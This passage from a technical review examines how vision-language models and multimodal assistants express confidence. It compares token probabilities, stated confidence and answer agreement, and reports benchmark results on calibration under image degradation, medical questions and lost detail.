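Suppose the zero-shot model gives three classes 60%, 30% and 10%, and adaptation changes this to 90%, 8% and 2%. The entropy falls from 0.90 to 0.38. A temperature of about 2.44 restores the entropy to 0.90 and gives 63%, 23% and 13%. This removes the extra certainty but keeps the adapted model's choice of class, even if the zero-shot model had preferred another. SaLS, which restores the range of the logits instead, would use a temperature of 2.12 and give the first class 67%.

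With hundreds of classes, the range and entropy can differ much more, because the range depends on the least likely class name while entropy depends on all the probabilities. The table compares average ECE, in points, on the four shifted sets. The temperature in the third column comes from labelled source data.

| Method | Uncorrected | One fitted temperature | SaLS | ZAEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
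| TPT | 12.09 | 6.74 | 9.97 | 5.64 |
| TPS | 28.47 | 14.14 | 25.10 | 8.19 |
| TDA | 10.93 | 7.05 | 9.33 | 5.59 |
| DPE | 22.37 | 10.80 | 18.09 | 6.68 |
| DLAE | 21.47 | 10.26 | 16.69 | 6.67 |

ZAEC gives the lowest average ECE for every adaptation method, but these averages, from 5.59 to 8.19 points, are still above the unadapted model's 4.97. Adaptation with ZAEC therefore trades some calibration for accuracy. The trade-off is good for DLAE, which adds 6.9 points of accuracy and 1.7 points of ECE. TPS with ZAEC is both less accurate and worse calibrated than DLAE with ZAEC.

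Jiang and colleagues found that restoring every image's zero-shot entropy calibrated TPT almost as well as restoring it only for images whose entropy had fallen. Average ECE on ImageNet and its four shifted versions was 5.29 points with the first method and 5.16 with the second. Restoring it only for images whose entropy had risen left ECE at 11.82, slightly worse than no correction. On DTD and ImageNet-V2, they also tried restoring a quarter, half or three quarters of the lost entropy, but full restoration worked best.

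Full restoration assumes that the zero-shot model was well calibrated. On Caltech101, it was underconfident. DPE raised its accuracy from 93.31% to 95.74% and increased its confidence enough to lower ECE from 5.07 to 1.69 points. ZAEC removed the added confidence, which raised ECE to 5.38, while SaLS lowered ECE to 0.92.

In Jiang and colleagues' results, ZAEC raised ECE in 12 of the 75 combinations of five methods and fifteen test sets. Ten of the 12 are on Caltech101, OxfordPets, Food101 and ImageNet-R, the four sets on which zero-shot CLIP was most accurate. A user who expects high accuracy therefore has reason to label a few dozen images and check whether the unadapted model is underconfident before applying the correction.

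## Where a multimodal assistant's confidence comes from

Because a multimodal assistant has no list of labels, its users have to choose how to get a confidence from it. The usual options are the probabilities of the answer's tokens, a confidence score that the model generates as text, and the agreement among repeated answers. These can differ widely for the same answer.

### From an image to an answer

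In the usual design, as Dang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Instinct vs. Reflection*, describe it, a lightweight bridge connects a vision encoder to a language model. The encoder turns the picture into a series of vectors, and the bridge converts these into the kind of vector the language model uses for words. The language model then takes the image vectors $v$ and the question $q$ together and writes the answer $y_1, \dots, y_L$ one token at a time. The probability of the whole answer is

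$$P(y \mid v,q) = \prod_{l=1}^{L} p(y_l \mid v, q, y_1, \dots, y_{l-1}).$$

This formula doesn't require the answer to depend on $v$. A language model learns from text which answers usually follow which questions, so "What colour is the banana?" makes "yellow" likely even without a picture. If the banana in the picture is green, the model may still write "yellow", and the sentence will be as fluent as a correct answer.

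How often a model can answer from the question alone depends on the test. In *Modality Fault Lines* (2026), models that received only the text scored 9 to 23 points above the 25% expected from guessing. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), a language model that never saw the X-rays answered 55.3% of questions correctly, while MedGemma-1.5-4B, which saw them, answered 58.2%. By contrast, removing the image lowered open models' scores by 34 to 61 points on the basic questions in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026). A model's high confidence doesn't show whether it relied on the image or the question.

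### Token probability

The product above falls with every extra token, so it penalises long answers. The usual remedy is to average the log-probabilities over the answer:

$$c_{\text{token}} = \exp\Bigl(\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\log p(y_l \mid v,q,y_1,\dots,y_{l-1})\Bigr).$$

Averaging creates the opposite problem, because easily predicted words can raise the confidence score of an uncertain answer. Suppose a model answers a question about a dog's breed with the single token "husky", at a probability of 40%. If it instead writes "The dog in the picture is a husky", with the same 40% on "husky" and 99% on each of the other seven words, the product of the probabilities is 37% but their geometric mean is 88%.

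Wording matters too, because different phrasings of the same answer share the probability between them, as synonyms do on a CLIP label list.

Multiple-choice questions avoid most of this. Dang and colleagues make the model answer with one option letter, then apply a softmax to the log-probabilities of the $K$ letters at that position. The resulting probabilities have the same form as CLIP's confidence, and they also sum to one even if every option is wrong.

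Another version uses the entropy of the distribution at each token, either averaged over the answer or taken at the token where it is highest, probably "husky" in the example. It works poorly at the low temperatures people often use to generate answers. If two tokens have probabilities of 60% and 40% at a temperature of 1, a temperature of 0.1 turns them into 98% and 2%, and the measured uncertainty almost disappears. In *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs*, Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues (2026) found that the highest token entropy gave an AUROC of 0.62 on short answers at a temperature of 0.1, and 0.75 when they took the entropy from a second pass at a temperature of 1.

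### Verbalized confidence

The simplest way to get a model's confidence is to ask for it. In *Overconfidence is Key*, Groot and Valdenegro-Toro (2024) added a request to "rate your confidence in your answer between 0 and 100%" to each question and specified the format "Answer (confidence%)". Dang and colleagues asked for a separate percentage for every option, which need not add up to 100, so a model can rate all the options low. They counted missing percentages as 50%, which could distort the results of models that often ignore the format.

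A model's stated confidence is a number it generates as text, like the rest of its answer, and models tend to reuse a few values. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023) found that language models of the time mostly gave multiples of 5 between 80% and 100%, perhaps imitating how people talk about confidence. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that text models with 3 to 9 billion parameters gave near-maximum confidence over 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage.

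Relying on a few stock confidence values limits how well a model's confidence can separate right answers from wrong ones. If a model reports 95% confidence for nine tenths of its right answers and nine tenths of its wrong ones, then 81% of the possible pairings of a right answer with a wrong one are ties. Even if it orders every other pair correctly, its AUROC can't exceed 0.595.

Changing the prompt only sometimes improves calibration. Dang and colleagues tried six prompts on small open assistants, including ones that asked the model to reason step by step, play a cautious expert or give a range. The models still reported 95 to 100% confidence in most answers. Step-by-step reasoning lowered the ECE of Qwen2-VL-7B on MMBench, a general test of visual understanding, from 16.77 to 6.99 points, but it made MiniCPM-V-2.6's calibration worse.

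Where token probabilities are available, a user can recover some of the detail that a stock value hides. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), which doesn't involve images, takes the probability $P(d)$ of each digit that could follow "0." in the stated confidence and computes

$$c = \sum_{d=0}^{9} P(d)\Bigl(\frac{d}{10}+0.05\Bigr).$$

If the model has a 60% probability of writing 9 as the first digit and a 40% probability of writing 7, it will most likely print a number in the nineties, but the formula gives 87%.

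A related method, P(true), prompts the model to label its own answer "True" or "False". The confidence is the probability the model assigns to "True" divided by the combined probability of both labels.

### Agreement among repeated answers

The third method asks the same question $N$ times, at a temperature high enough for the answers to vary, and counts how many match the answer $a$ that the user will see:

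$$c_{\text{agree}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[a_n \text{ means the same as } a].$$

Semantic entropy is a variant that groups the answers by meaning, usually with another language model, and takes the entropy of the group sizes or probabilities. If seven of ten answers are "husky", two are "malamute" and one is "wolf", the agreement is 70% and the semantic entropy is 0.80.

Ten samples give a rough estimate. If the model would say "husky" 70% of the time in the long run, the measured share will typically be off by about 14 points. Short answers also vary little. Seifi and colleagues found that ten answers to a multiple-choice question fell into 1.4 to 2.3 groups on average, compared with 5.2 to 5.6 for free-form questions.

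Agreement shows that a model is consistent, but a model can be consistently wrong, for example by mistaking every malamute for a husky. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), agreement had the highest rank correlation with correctness for the text model gpt-4.1-mini on hard science questions, but the correlation was only 0.31. With 50 questions, its lead over the other signals could be due to chance.

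### What each signal costs and where it works

Seifi and colleagues compared these methods on twelve open assistants from the InternVL and QwenVL families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. The table gives average AUROC by answer length, and each method's compute relative to generating one answer. Kernel language entropy is a version of semantic entropy that measures how similar the samples are instead of sorting them into separate groups.

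| Signal | Needs token probabilities | Cost | Short answers | One sentence | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number | No | 1× | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| P(true) | Yes | 2× | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Highest token entropy, temperature 0.1 | Yes | 1× | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Highest token entropy, second pass at 1 | Yes | 2× | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | Optional | 11× | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
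| Kernel language entropy, ten samples | No | 11× | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.74 |

Token entropy is nearly as good as the best method on short answers but little better than chance on long ones, where no single token decides whether the answer is right. P(true) works well at every length and improves with model size. For models of 26 billion parameters or more, it scored 0.76 on long answers, compared with 0.72 for kernel language entropy, and used a fraction of the compute.

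None of the signals is strong enough to rely on alone. With the error rate among accepted answers capped at 20%, kernel language entropy let the models answer 46% of questions on average. The models were right on 61% of all questions, so a signal that ranked every correct answer above every wrong one would have let them answer about three quarters.

Users of closed models have fewer options. They can always ask the model for a confidence score or repeat the question, and can compute semantic entropy by counting the answers that share each meaning. Whether they can get token probabilities depends on the provider. Dang and colleagues obtained them for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, but Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *Confidence Comes from Experience* that most interfaces to frontier models don't offer them.

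### When token probability and stated confidence disagree

In April 2026, Dang and colleagues compared the two single-answer signals on GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and five open assistants. They used six multiple-choice benchmarks, ranging from school science to university-level problems.

On MMBench, MMStar and ConBench, which test general visual understanding and reasoning, token probability separated right from wrong answers better than stated confidence did for all seven models. Token probability also had the lower ECE in 13 of 15 comparisons for the open models. For both GPT models, however, stated confidence had the lower ECE on all three benchmarks, so a signal can be better at finding errors and still be less well calibrated.

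The ranking can also reverse on harder questions. On MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level problems with images, token probability had an AUROC of 0.32 for InternVL2.5-4B, worse than chance, while the model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.78. Three other open models showed the same reversal.

GPT-4o's extreme result on AI2D, a set of science diagrams, needs caution. Its token probabilities had an ECE of 54.85 points, an AUROC near chance, and an average precision (the share of right answers among the more confident ones, averaged over thresholds) of about 24%. With a near-random ranking, average precision should be close to accuracy, yet the paper lists GPT-4o's accuracy as 68%. An error in reading the option probabilities may explain this better than extreme overconfidence does.

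To combine the signals, Dang and colleagues compute five features $\phi_j$ for each answer: the token probability, the stated confidence, how closely the two match, the gap between the top two options, and the negative entropy over the options. They convert the first three to log-odds and fit

$$\hat{q} = \sigma\Bigl(b+\sum_{j=1}^{5} w_j\,\phi_j\Bigr), \qquad w_j \ge 0,$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, on labelled questions. The restriction on the weights means that a stronger signal can never lower the confidence. A final adjustment to $b$ makes the average confidence equal the accuracy on a validation set, without changing the ranking. The table shows the results on MMStar, whose questions were chosen because they need the image.

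| Model | ECE, token (points) | ECE, stated | ECE, combined | AUROC, token | AUROC, stated | AUROC, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28.37 | 21.68 | 7.74 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 20.12 | 20.44 | 7.05 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| InternVL2.5-4B | 18.74 | 26.97 | 10.66 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| MiniCPM-V-2.6 | 17.11 | 26.87 | 6.82 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 12.30 | 29.32 | 8.68 | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.67 |
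| Phi-3.5-Vision | 24.60 | 46.55 | 13.99 | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.57 |

Combining the signals improved calibration for every model but ranking for only two of the six. The comparison is with uncorrected confidences, so much of the gain in calibration may come from the labelled data and not from having two signals. Fitting the same kind of curve to token probability alone would show how much the second signal adds. Adjusting $b$ also requires the accuracy on the new material, which a user facing a distribution shift usually doesn't know.

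### The same answer with a different confidence

A model's confidence can change even when its answer does not. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) tested four open assistants with 2 to 12 billion parameters on three sets of questions. On ordinary images, confidence signals read from inside the models had a median AUROC of 0.72 to 0.83. Small, deliberate changes to the images left every word of the answers the same, but wrong answers then tended to get higher confidence than right ones.

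A stable answer is therefore no evidence that the model's confidence in it is sound. However, this result concerns deliberate manipulation and doesn't show how often ordinary changes in lighting or image quality have a similar effect.

### How well calibrated assistants have been

In December 2023, Groot and Valdenegro-Toro ran an early test using 39 photographs taken in Japan and deliberately hard questions, such as how many lanterns float on a river. GPT-4V was right 51.2% of the time, with an average stated confidence of 62.6% and an ECE of 11.3 points. Gemini Pro Vision was right 50.0% of the time, with an average confidence of 88.4% and an ECE of 38.4 points. Asked to count a large flock of birds, GPT-4V declined and gave 0% confidence, while Gemini answered "100" with 80% confidence.

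With 39 images, chance alone moves the measured accuracy by about 8 points. That is far too little to explain Gemini's overconfidence, but it might explain GPT-4V's.

Newer closed models are better calibrated on easier questions. Dang and colleagues report an ECE of about 4 to 5 points on MMBench for the stated confidence of GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with 38 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The table gives Zhang and colleagues' results, published in September 2026, on about 1,730 questions from MMMU-Pro, a harder benchmark.

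| Model | Accuracy (%) | ECE, stated (points) | ECE, agreement of ten | AUROC, stated | AUROC, agreement of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68 | 23.1 | 15.9 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 85 | 13.0 | 10.2 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 73 | 15.2 | 13.0 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73 | 4.7 | 18.6 | 0.84 | 0.76 |

Calibration depends on more than accuracy. Qwen3.5-397B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were equally accurate, but the ECE of Qwen's stated confidence was three times as large as Claude's. The best confidence signal also differs between models. For Claude, a single stated confidence was better calibrated and more useful for detecting errors than confidence estimated from ten repeated answers, perhaps because the model often repeats its mistakes. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the estimate from repeated answers was better on both measures.

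Zhang and colleagues also tried using a model's track record. Their method finds 50 past tasks that resemble the current one and on which the model stated a similar confidence, and checks how often the model was right. It then shows the model this record, asks for a new estimate, and averages the two numbers. This lowered ECE on MMMU-Pro to between 3.1 and 5.8 points for all four models. But the method requires graded answers to similar tasks. When the record came from a different family of tasks, such as text problems used for a coding test, AUROC fell by a median of 0.08.

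## Overconfidence on degraded and out-of-domain images

An assistant's accuracy falls when noise, blur or darkness makes an image harder to read. The assistant stays calibrated only if its confidence falls by the same amount. In most of the tests below, confidence falls much less, and in some it hardly changes.

### The first tests, on GPT-4 Vision and its contemporaries

*Know What You do Not Know* (Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro, 2025) tested GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus. Newer models have replaced all three, so its figures are mainly of historical interest.

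The researchers used 36 everyday questions about photographs, 29 deliberately hard questions about Japanese photographs collected by Groot and Valdenegro-Toro, and 13 counting questions from the same collection. Each model saw every image in its original form and in 15 degraded versions, with Gaussian noise, defocus blur or JPEG compression at five levels of severity. The researchers prompted the models to state their confidence as a percentage, or to give a 95% confidence interval for counting questions. They marked more than 3,700 answers by hand.

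In one example of the typical failure, researchers asked GPT-4 Vision what was on a sheep. It correctly named the tag on the sheep's ear, with 95% confidence. After they added noise to the image at the second level of severity, it answered that there was nothing unusual, again with 95% confidence.

On the everyday questions, accuracy fell slightly as corruption became more severe, while confidence stayed fairly stable. Average confidence exceeded accuracy for every model, corruption and severity. ECE rose steeply with noise for Claude and Gemini, but hardly at all with blur or compression. On the hard questions, the gap between confidence and accuracy widened with all three types of corruption. A linear fit of ECE against severity explained at least 68% of the variation for each of the nine model-corruption pairs, compared with 11% to 93% on the everyday questions.

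Each of those lines has only six data points, and with 29 questions, a measured accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. The trend is more reliable than any single value because the same questions are used at every severity.

The researchers left refusals out of both accuracy and ECE. The questions a model refuses are probably ones it would have got wrong, so leaving them out makes the model look more accurate. GPT-4 Vision had the lowest ECE on both sets of questions, but it also refused blurred images more often than the other two models, which may partly explain its low ECE. Refusals can't explain the whole difference, because the three models refused noisy versions of the everyday questions about equally often and still differed in ECE.

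The models did worst at counting. Their 95% intervals contained the right number less than a quarter of the time in most conditions, even for undamaged photographs. Their best guesses were often reasonably close, but the intervals around them were far too narrow. Out of 208 counting queries per model, GPT-4 Vision refused nine, Gemini two and Claude none.

Noise also lowers the accuracy of newer models. *Modality Fault Lines* tested 14 systems that take text, sound, and images or video together, using damaged inputs. Heavy visual noise was among the most harmful kinds of damage, while low resolution and defocus blur lowered accuracy only slightly. These results cover only accuracy, so they don't show whether the models' confidence fell with it.

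### Two small models in poor light

Borszukovszki and colleagues could only ask the models to state their confidence as a number, because they had no access to token probabilities. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, compared both signals on two open models of about 2 billion parameters, Qwen2-VL-2B and SmolVLM. The test used 100 photographs of dishes, each with four possible names. Each photograph appeared clean and at three severities of each of six simulated phone-camera faults: compression, motion blur, low light, glare, tilt, and shrinking followed by enlarging. This makes 19 conditions and 1,900 answers per model.

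Qwen2-VL's average stated confidence stayed between 87% and 90% in all 19 conditions. The table shows six of these conditions, with ECE for the stated confidence and AUROC for both signals.

| Condition | Accuracy (%) | Wrong answers | ECE, stated (points) | AUROC, stated | AUROC, token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99 | 1 | 9.0 | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| Strong motion blur | 93 | 7 | 4.7 | 0.57 | 0.96 |
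| Strong shrinking | 92 | 8 | 3.6 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Moderate low light | 92 | 8 | 3.9 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Strong glare | 87 | 13 | 5.5 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Severe low light | 22 | 78 | 65.0 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

Token probability separated right from wrong answers well in most conditions, and stated confidence mostly did not. The evidence is weaker than the number of conditions suggests. Ferdous calls the difference statistically robust in four conditions where the two signals' confidence intervals don't overlap. But accuracy was 99% in all four, so each comparison depends on a single wrong answer. The intervals come from resampling the same 100 answers, which can't show how other mistakes would have ranked. The evidence is better for strong motion blur and strong shrinking, where the intervals also don't overlap and the model made seven or eight mistakes.

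In severe low light, which cuts brightness to 15% and adds noise, Qwen2-VL's accuracy fell by 77 points. Its stated confidence fell by only 3 points, to 87%, and its token probability fell by 6 points. Token probability also no longer reliably detected errors, with an AUROC of 0.62 (interval 0.48 to 0.75).

That low AUROC is less worrying than the model's miscalibration. Guessing among four names gives 25% accuracy, and the model did no better, so most of its right answers were probably lucky. No signal can distinguish lucky guesses from unlucky ones in advance. But the model could still have been calibrated if its confidence had dropped to about 25% on every dark photograph.

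SmolVLM was also overconfident in severe low light, where its accuracy fell from 97% to 42% but its average token probability fell only from 0.94 to 0.84. In other conditions, its token probability was less reliable than Qwen2-VL's at indicating whether an answer was correct, and several confidence intervals included chance. SmolVLM gave a readable confidence number in only one of fifteen trial prompts, so Ferdous could not compare its stated confidence with its token probability.

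These findings come from one independent author, who tested two models of similar size on one set of food photographs, with about 100 answers per condition. The image damage was added by software. The prompt included an example reply with a confidence of 85, which may also have influenced Qwen2-VL's stated confidence.

Token probability is not a reliable confidence signal for every model. In *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, Erol (2026) measured it for a compressed version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 2,000 open questions about ordinary, undamaged photographs. The probability was about 0.999 for nearly every answer, but only 55.6% of the answers were correct, which implies an ECE of about 44 points. A low generation temperature could explain this. Checking that token probability varies across answers before relying on it would reveal the problem.

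### How a nearly constant confidence can look well calibrated

A model that gives every answer the same confidence has a low ECE whenever its accuracy is close to that number, as in the earlier example of a constant 74% confidence. On the strongly shrunk photographs, Qwen2-VL stated a confidence of about 90% and was right 92% of the time. Its ECE of 3.6 points would normally count as good calibration, but its AUROC was exactly 0.50, so using its confidence to find the eight mistakes would have worked no better than picking answers at random.

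Degrading an image can make a model look better calibrated even when its confidence estimates have not improved. Qwen2-VL was underconfident by about 9 points on clean photographs. Shrinking the photographs lowered its accuracy towards the confidence it was already stating, so its ECE fell from 9.0 to 3.6 points. The model's failure to adjust its confidence became visible in ECE only under severe low light, which pushed accuracy far below the stated confidence.

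A test on damaged images should report AUROC alongside ECE, as well as average confidence and accuracy at each severity. If confidence and accuracy both stay flat as severity increases, the damage was harmless, but if confidence stays flat above falling accuracy, it isn't responding to the damage.

### Why a temperature fitted on clean photographs failed in the dark

Borszukovszki and colleagues had suggested that temperature scaling might cure overconfidence in assistants. Ferdous tried it on Qwen2-VL's stated confidence, fitting one temperature on clean photographs and applying it to all 19 conditions. The fitted value was 0.50. For a single stated number $c$, the published results fit the two-outcome version of the usual formula:

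$$c' = \frac{c^{1/T}}{c^{1/T} + (1-c)^{1/T}}.$$

A temperature of $T = 0.5$ raises a confidence of 90% to 98.8%. This corrected the model's underconfidence on clean photographs, lowering ECE from 0.090 to 0.002. In severe low light, where the model was already far too confident, the same temperature raised its confidence from about 87% to 98%, and ECE rose from 0.650 to 0.756.

Ferdous attributes this failure to the nearly constant stated confidence, since rescaling can't add information that the confidence never contained. That explains why the correction could not improve error detection. But ECE increased simply because the correction moved confidence in the wrong direction. The same thing happened on a smaller scale in four other conditions, all with accuracy of 93% or less, including moderate low light and strong glare.

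A temperature fitted on the dark photographs themselves would have helped only partly. Raising $T$ lowers any confidence above 50% towards 50%, but never below it. Accuracy was 22%, so at least 28 points of overconfidence would remain. A user would do better to check the brightness of each photograph before sending it to the model, and Ferdous recommends a check of this kind.

For zero-shot CLIP models, a temperature fitted on photographs also improved calibration on sketches, on average, because the models were usually either overconfident on both or underconfident on both. Qwen2-VL was overconfident on one of clean and dark photographs and underconfident on the other, so no single temperature could have corrected both.

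### Medical questions

Du, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs*, asked four open assistants 1,179 closed questions about medical images. The questions came from three collections, Med-VQA, VQA-RAD and SLAKE, which include X-rays and CT scans. LLaVA-Med and MedVLM-R1 are medical models, while LLaVA-NeXT and Molmo are general ones. The researchers first asked each model for an answer and a confidence, then tried several corrections. Their own method has three steps:

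1. Ask for an answer and a confidence, with a warning that the model "will be punished" for a confident mistake.
2. Challenge the answer and record how the model defends or changes it.
3. Give the question, the answer, the confidence and the defence to a text-only model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, and use the confidence that it assigns.

The table shows averages over the three collections.

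| Model | ECE, stated (points) | ECE, three-step method | AUROC, stated | AUROC, three-step method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med | 44.3 | 26.2 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 32.7 | 18.1 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Molmo | 27.4 | 19.8 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| MedVLM-R1 | 25.6 | 14.5 | 0.50 | 0.59 |

Before correction, the models' stated confidence was far from their accuracy, and a doctor could learn almost nothing from it about which answers were wrong. The three-step method lowered ECE by 28% to 45%, but AUROC stayed close to chance. Most of the improvement could therefore come from lowering confidence on every answer, which a user with some labelled questions could do without any interrogation. Du and colleagues did not compare their method with this simple adjustment.

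The judge in the third step is not given the image, so it can catch a misread scan only if the mistake shows in the text. Most of the improvement seems to come from the challenge. Without the warning about punishment, the method gave average ECEs of 27.1 points for LLaVA-Med, 17.9 for LLaVA-NeXT and 21.4 for Molmo, close to the values in the table. The warning alone lowered LLaVA-Med's ECE by about 2 points and did not improve the calibration of the other three models.

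Another correction was to ask each model for several guesses, each with a probability, and take the highest probability as its confidence. This lowered MedVLM-R1's ECE to 19.6 points and raised its AUROC to 0.61, but it raised Molmo's ECE to 39.7. LLaVA-Med had an ECE of about 43 and an AUROC of exactly 0.50 on every collection, the same AUROC it would have if its confidence never varied.

Du and colleagues suggest that training on medical data may harm calibration, because LLaVA-Med had the highest ECE. But the other medical model, MedVLM-R1, had the lowest. The two were also trained differently, MedVLM-R1 with reinforcement learning, so comparing the study's four models can't isolate the effect of medical data. The study also didn't test ordinary photographs, so its results don't show how much of the error comes from the medical subject. CLIP-type medical classifiers, by contrast, were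 mostly underconfident after tuning.

### Details that disappear before the model sees them

An image that is sharp on the user's screen can be degraded by the time it reaches the assistant. Vohra and Xu (2026), in *Know When to Zoom*, describe how online services shrink large pictures to fit their limits. A car 20 pixels wide in a drone photograph of 8,000 by 6,000 pixels reaches Claude about 6 pixels wide. This matters most for satellite and aerial pictures, where the relevant object may cover only a few pixels even before the picture is shrunk.

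Vohra and Xu asked current assistants 601 multiple-choice questions about small objects in large photographs, 130 of them from remote sensing. Every question included the option that the image does not show enough detail. When shrinking the image had erased the relevant detail, Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Gemini 3.8 Flash each chose this option about half the time. The Gemini models gave a confident wrong answer in 43 to 48% of all cases with lost detail, which means nearly all their remaining answers were wrong and confident. The Claude models gave a confident wrong answer in only 5 to 9% of all such cases, so most of their remaining answers must have been less confident or right by luck.

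This difference has a practical use. Cutting a photograph into tiles and sending them at full size raised the accuracy of the Claude and Gemini models by 11 to 15 points, but used more computation. With Claude, sending tiles only after an unsure reply came within 1.4 points of the accuracy of always sending them, and used 62 to 70% as many image tokens. An advance check based on the image's size and the smallest text the model can read missed most of the gain. That check must assume how large the relevant detail is, whereas the model replies after looking for it. A dark photograph is different because its brightness can be measured before anyone asks a question.

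The rates of confident mistakes pool satellite images with street scenes and other photographs, so they include no separate figure for satellite images. *EarthJev* (2026) evaluates calibration on land-cover questions about Sentinel-2 satellite images. But its model is purpose-built and returns a probability for every option instead of writing an answer, so its calibration is weak evidence about how well general assistants are calibrated.

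### Noticing a poor image and lowering confidence

An assistant can be overconfident on a poor image for two reasons. It may fail to detect that the image is poor, or it may detect this and still give its answer high confidence. Better vision or a separate quality check would help with the first problem but not necessarily with the second. Most of the studies above record only an answer and a confidence score. Ferdous's test, for instance, forced a choice among four dishes, so it can't show whether Qwen2-VL detected that the photographs were dark.

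Borszukovszki and colleagues found signs of the first problem in their models' written replies. The models more often recognised heavy blur and refused to answer, but they sometimes interpreted noise as part of the scene, and in a few cases described the noisy photograph as a pointillist painting. A model that interprets noise as a painting style has no basis for treating the image as degraded. In the paper's ethics section, however, they write that GPT-4 Vision detected noise but not the other kinds of damage. The refusal rates fit the description of the replies better, because GPT-4 Vision stood out from the other two models on blur but not on noise.

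Two capable models can also differ greatly in how often they indicate that something is unreadable. Oamen, Osei and colleagues (2026), in *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?*, blurred single labels in charts from scientific papers, choosing ones that a reader could not infer from the rest of the figure. GPT-5.2 invented content for the blurred part in 96% of cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which described and interpreted clear charts about as well as GPT-5.2, expressed uncertainty in 71%. In one chart, GPT-5.2 replaced the blurred label "Academic Funding" with "Customer Support", a category that appeared nowhere in the figure. The study didn't collect confidence scores, so it measures only the uncertainty expressed in the models' answers.

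Vohra and Xu separated the two problems in a second experiment, modelled on an optician's chart. They printed random five-character codes on a plain background and circled them in red to mark their location. For each image, they asked the model for the code, whether it was readable, and a confidence from 0 to 100. They then examined the images in which the text was less than half the size that a model could read 50% of the time. No model read any of these codes correctly.

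In 98% of these cases, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol either called the code readable or stated a confidence of at least 70, but every one of those replies also reported that the code was unreadable. The high confidence referred to that judgement, not to a reading of the code. Scoring these replies by the code alone would make the models look extremely overconfident, because it would count accurate admissions as confident errors. A prompt therefore needs to specify what the confidence refers to, especially when the model is allowed to say that it cannot see.

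None of the seven models tended to report having read the erased codes, but the Claude and Gemini models reported that a detail was lost in real photographs only about half the time. The prompt for the codes asked directly whether they were legible, and a random code can't be guessed from context, whereas a car park suggests plausible colours for a car and a chart about spending suggests plausible labels. These differences may explain why models fill in missing parts of realistic images more readily, but no experiment has varied the prompt and the context separately.

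Evidence on the second problem, high confidence despite a visible reason for doubt, is less direct. In *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark*, Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Parvez (2026) gave models a video, a sound and a text about the same thing, such as a barking dog, then replaced some of them with unrelated material. Each input remained clear, so the difficulty came from the conflict between them. With two of the three replaced, Gemini 2.5's accuracy fell from 96.5% to 70.5%, while its average token probability fell only from 99.7% to 98.5%. In this condition, accuracy averaged about 61% across all ten models, and the eight models with available token probabilities each averaged at least 78% confidence.

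Asking the models to reason step by step raised accuracy for most of them but made their confidence less responsive. Both versions of Qwen3-Omni then had an average confidence of 100.0% in every condition, even when all three parts conflicted. This is probably because the final letter follows almost automatically from the reasoning already written, so its probability no longer reflects doubt about the picture.

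A model's stated confidence may also depend little on what it has written about the image. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) tested this in Qwen3-VL-8B, which gave separate scores for its confidence in what it saw and in its reasoning. The study varied parts of the written reasoning and compared the resulting probabilities of each visual score. In roughly 64 to 73% of cases, the probabilities barely changed. After extra training for calibration, that share rose to between 70 and 79%. If the same holds when the reasoning mentions blur or darkness, a model could describe the defect correctly and still state its usual confidence. Other training methods, such as the one in *Ranking-Aware Calibration for Reliable Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), use deliberately corrupted images to teach a model when to lower its confidence.

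## Confidence with text, with an image and with the image missing

A fair comparison of a model's calibration on text and on images gives it each problem twice, with the same information, once as text and once as an image. Comparing ECE on an ordinary text test with ECE on an ordinary image test can't show whether calibration on text carries over to images, because the questions differ in difficulty as well as in form.

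### The same problem as text and as an image

IsoBench contains problems of this kind in mathematics, games, science and algorithms. For example, a function appears both as a formula and as a plot, and a network appears both as a table of numbers and as a drawing. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used IsoBench in *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* to compare the stated confidence of ten assistants. Each assistant reasoned step by step, then gave an answer and its confidence as a percentage. The table shows ECE in points for eight of them.

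| Model | All problems, image | All problems, text | Mathematics, image | Mathematics, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 3.7 | 8.1 | 8.8 | 7.5 |
| o4-mini | 11.0 | 5.8 | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| o1 | 26.5 | 10.9 | 18.7 | 0.7 |
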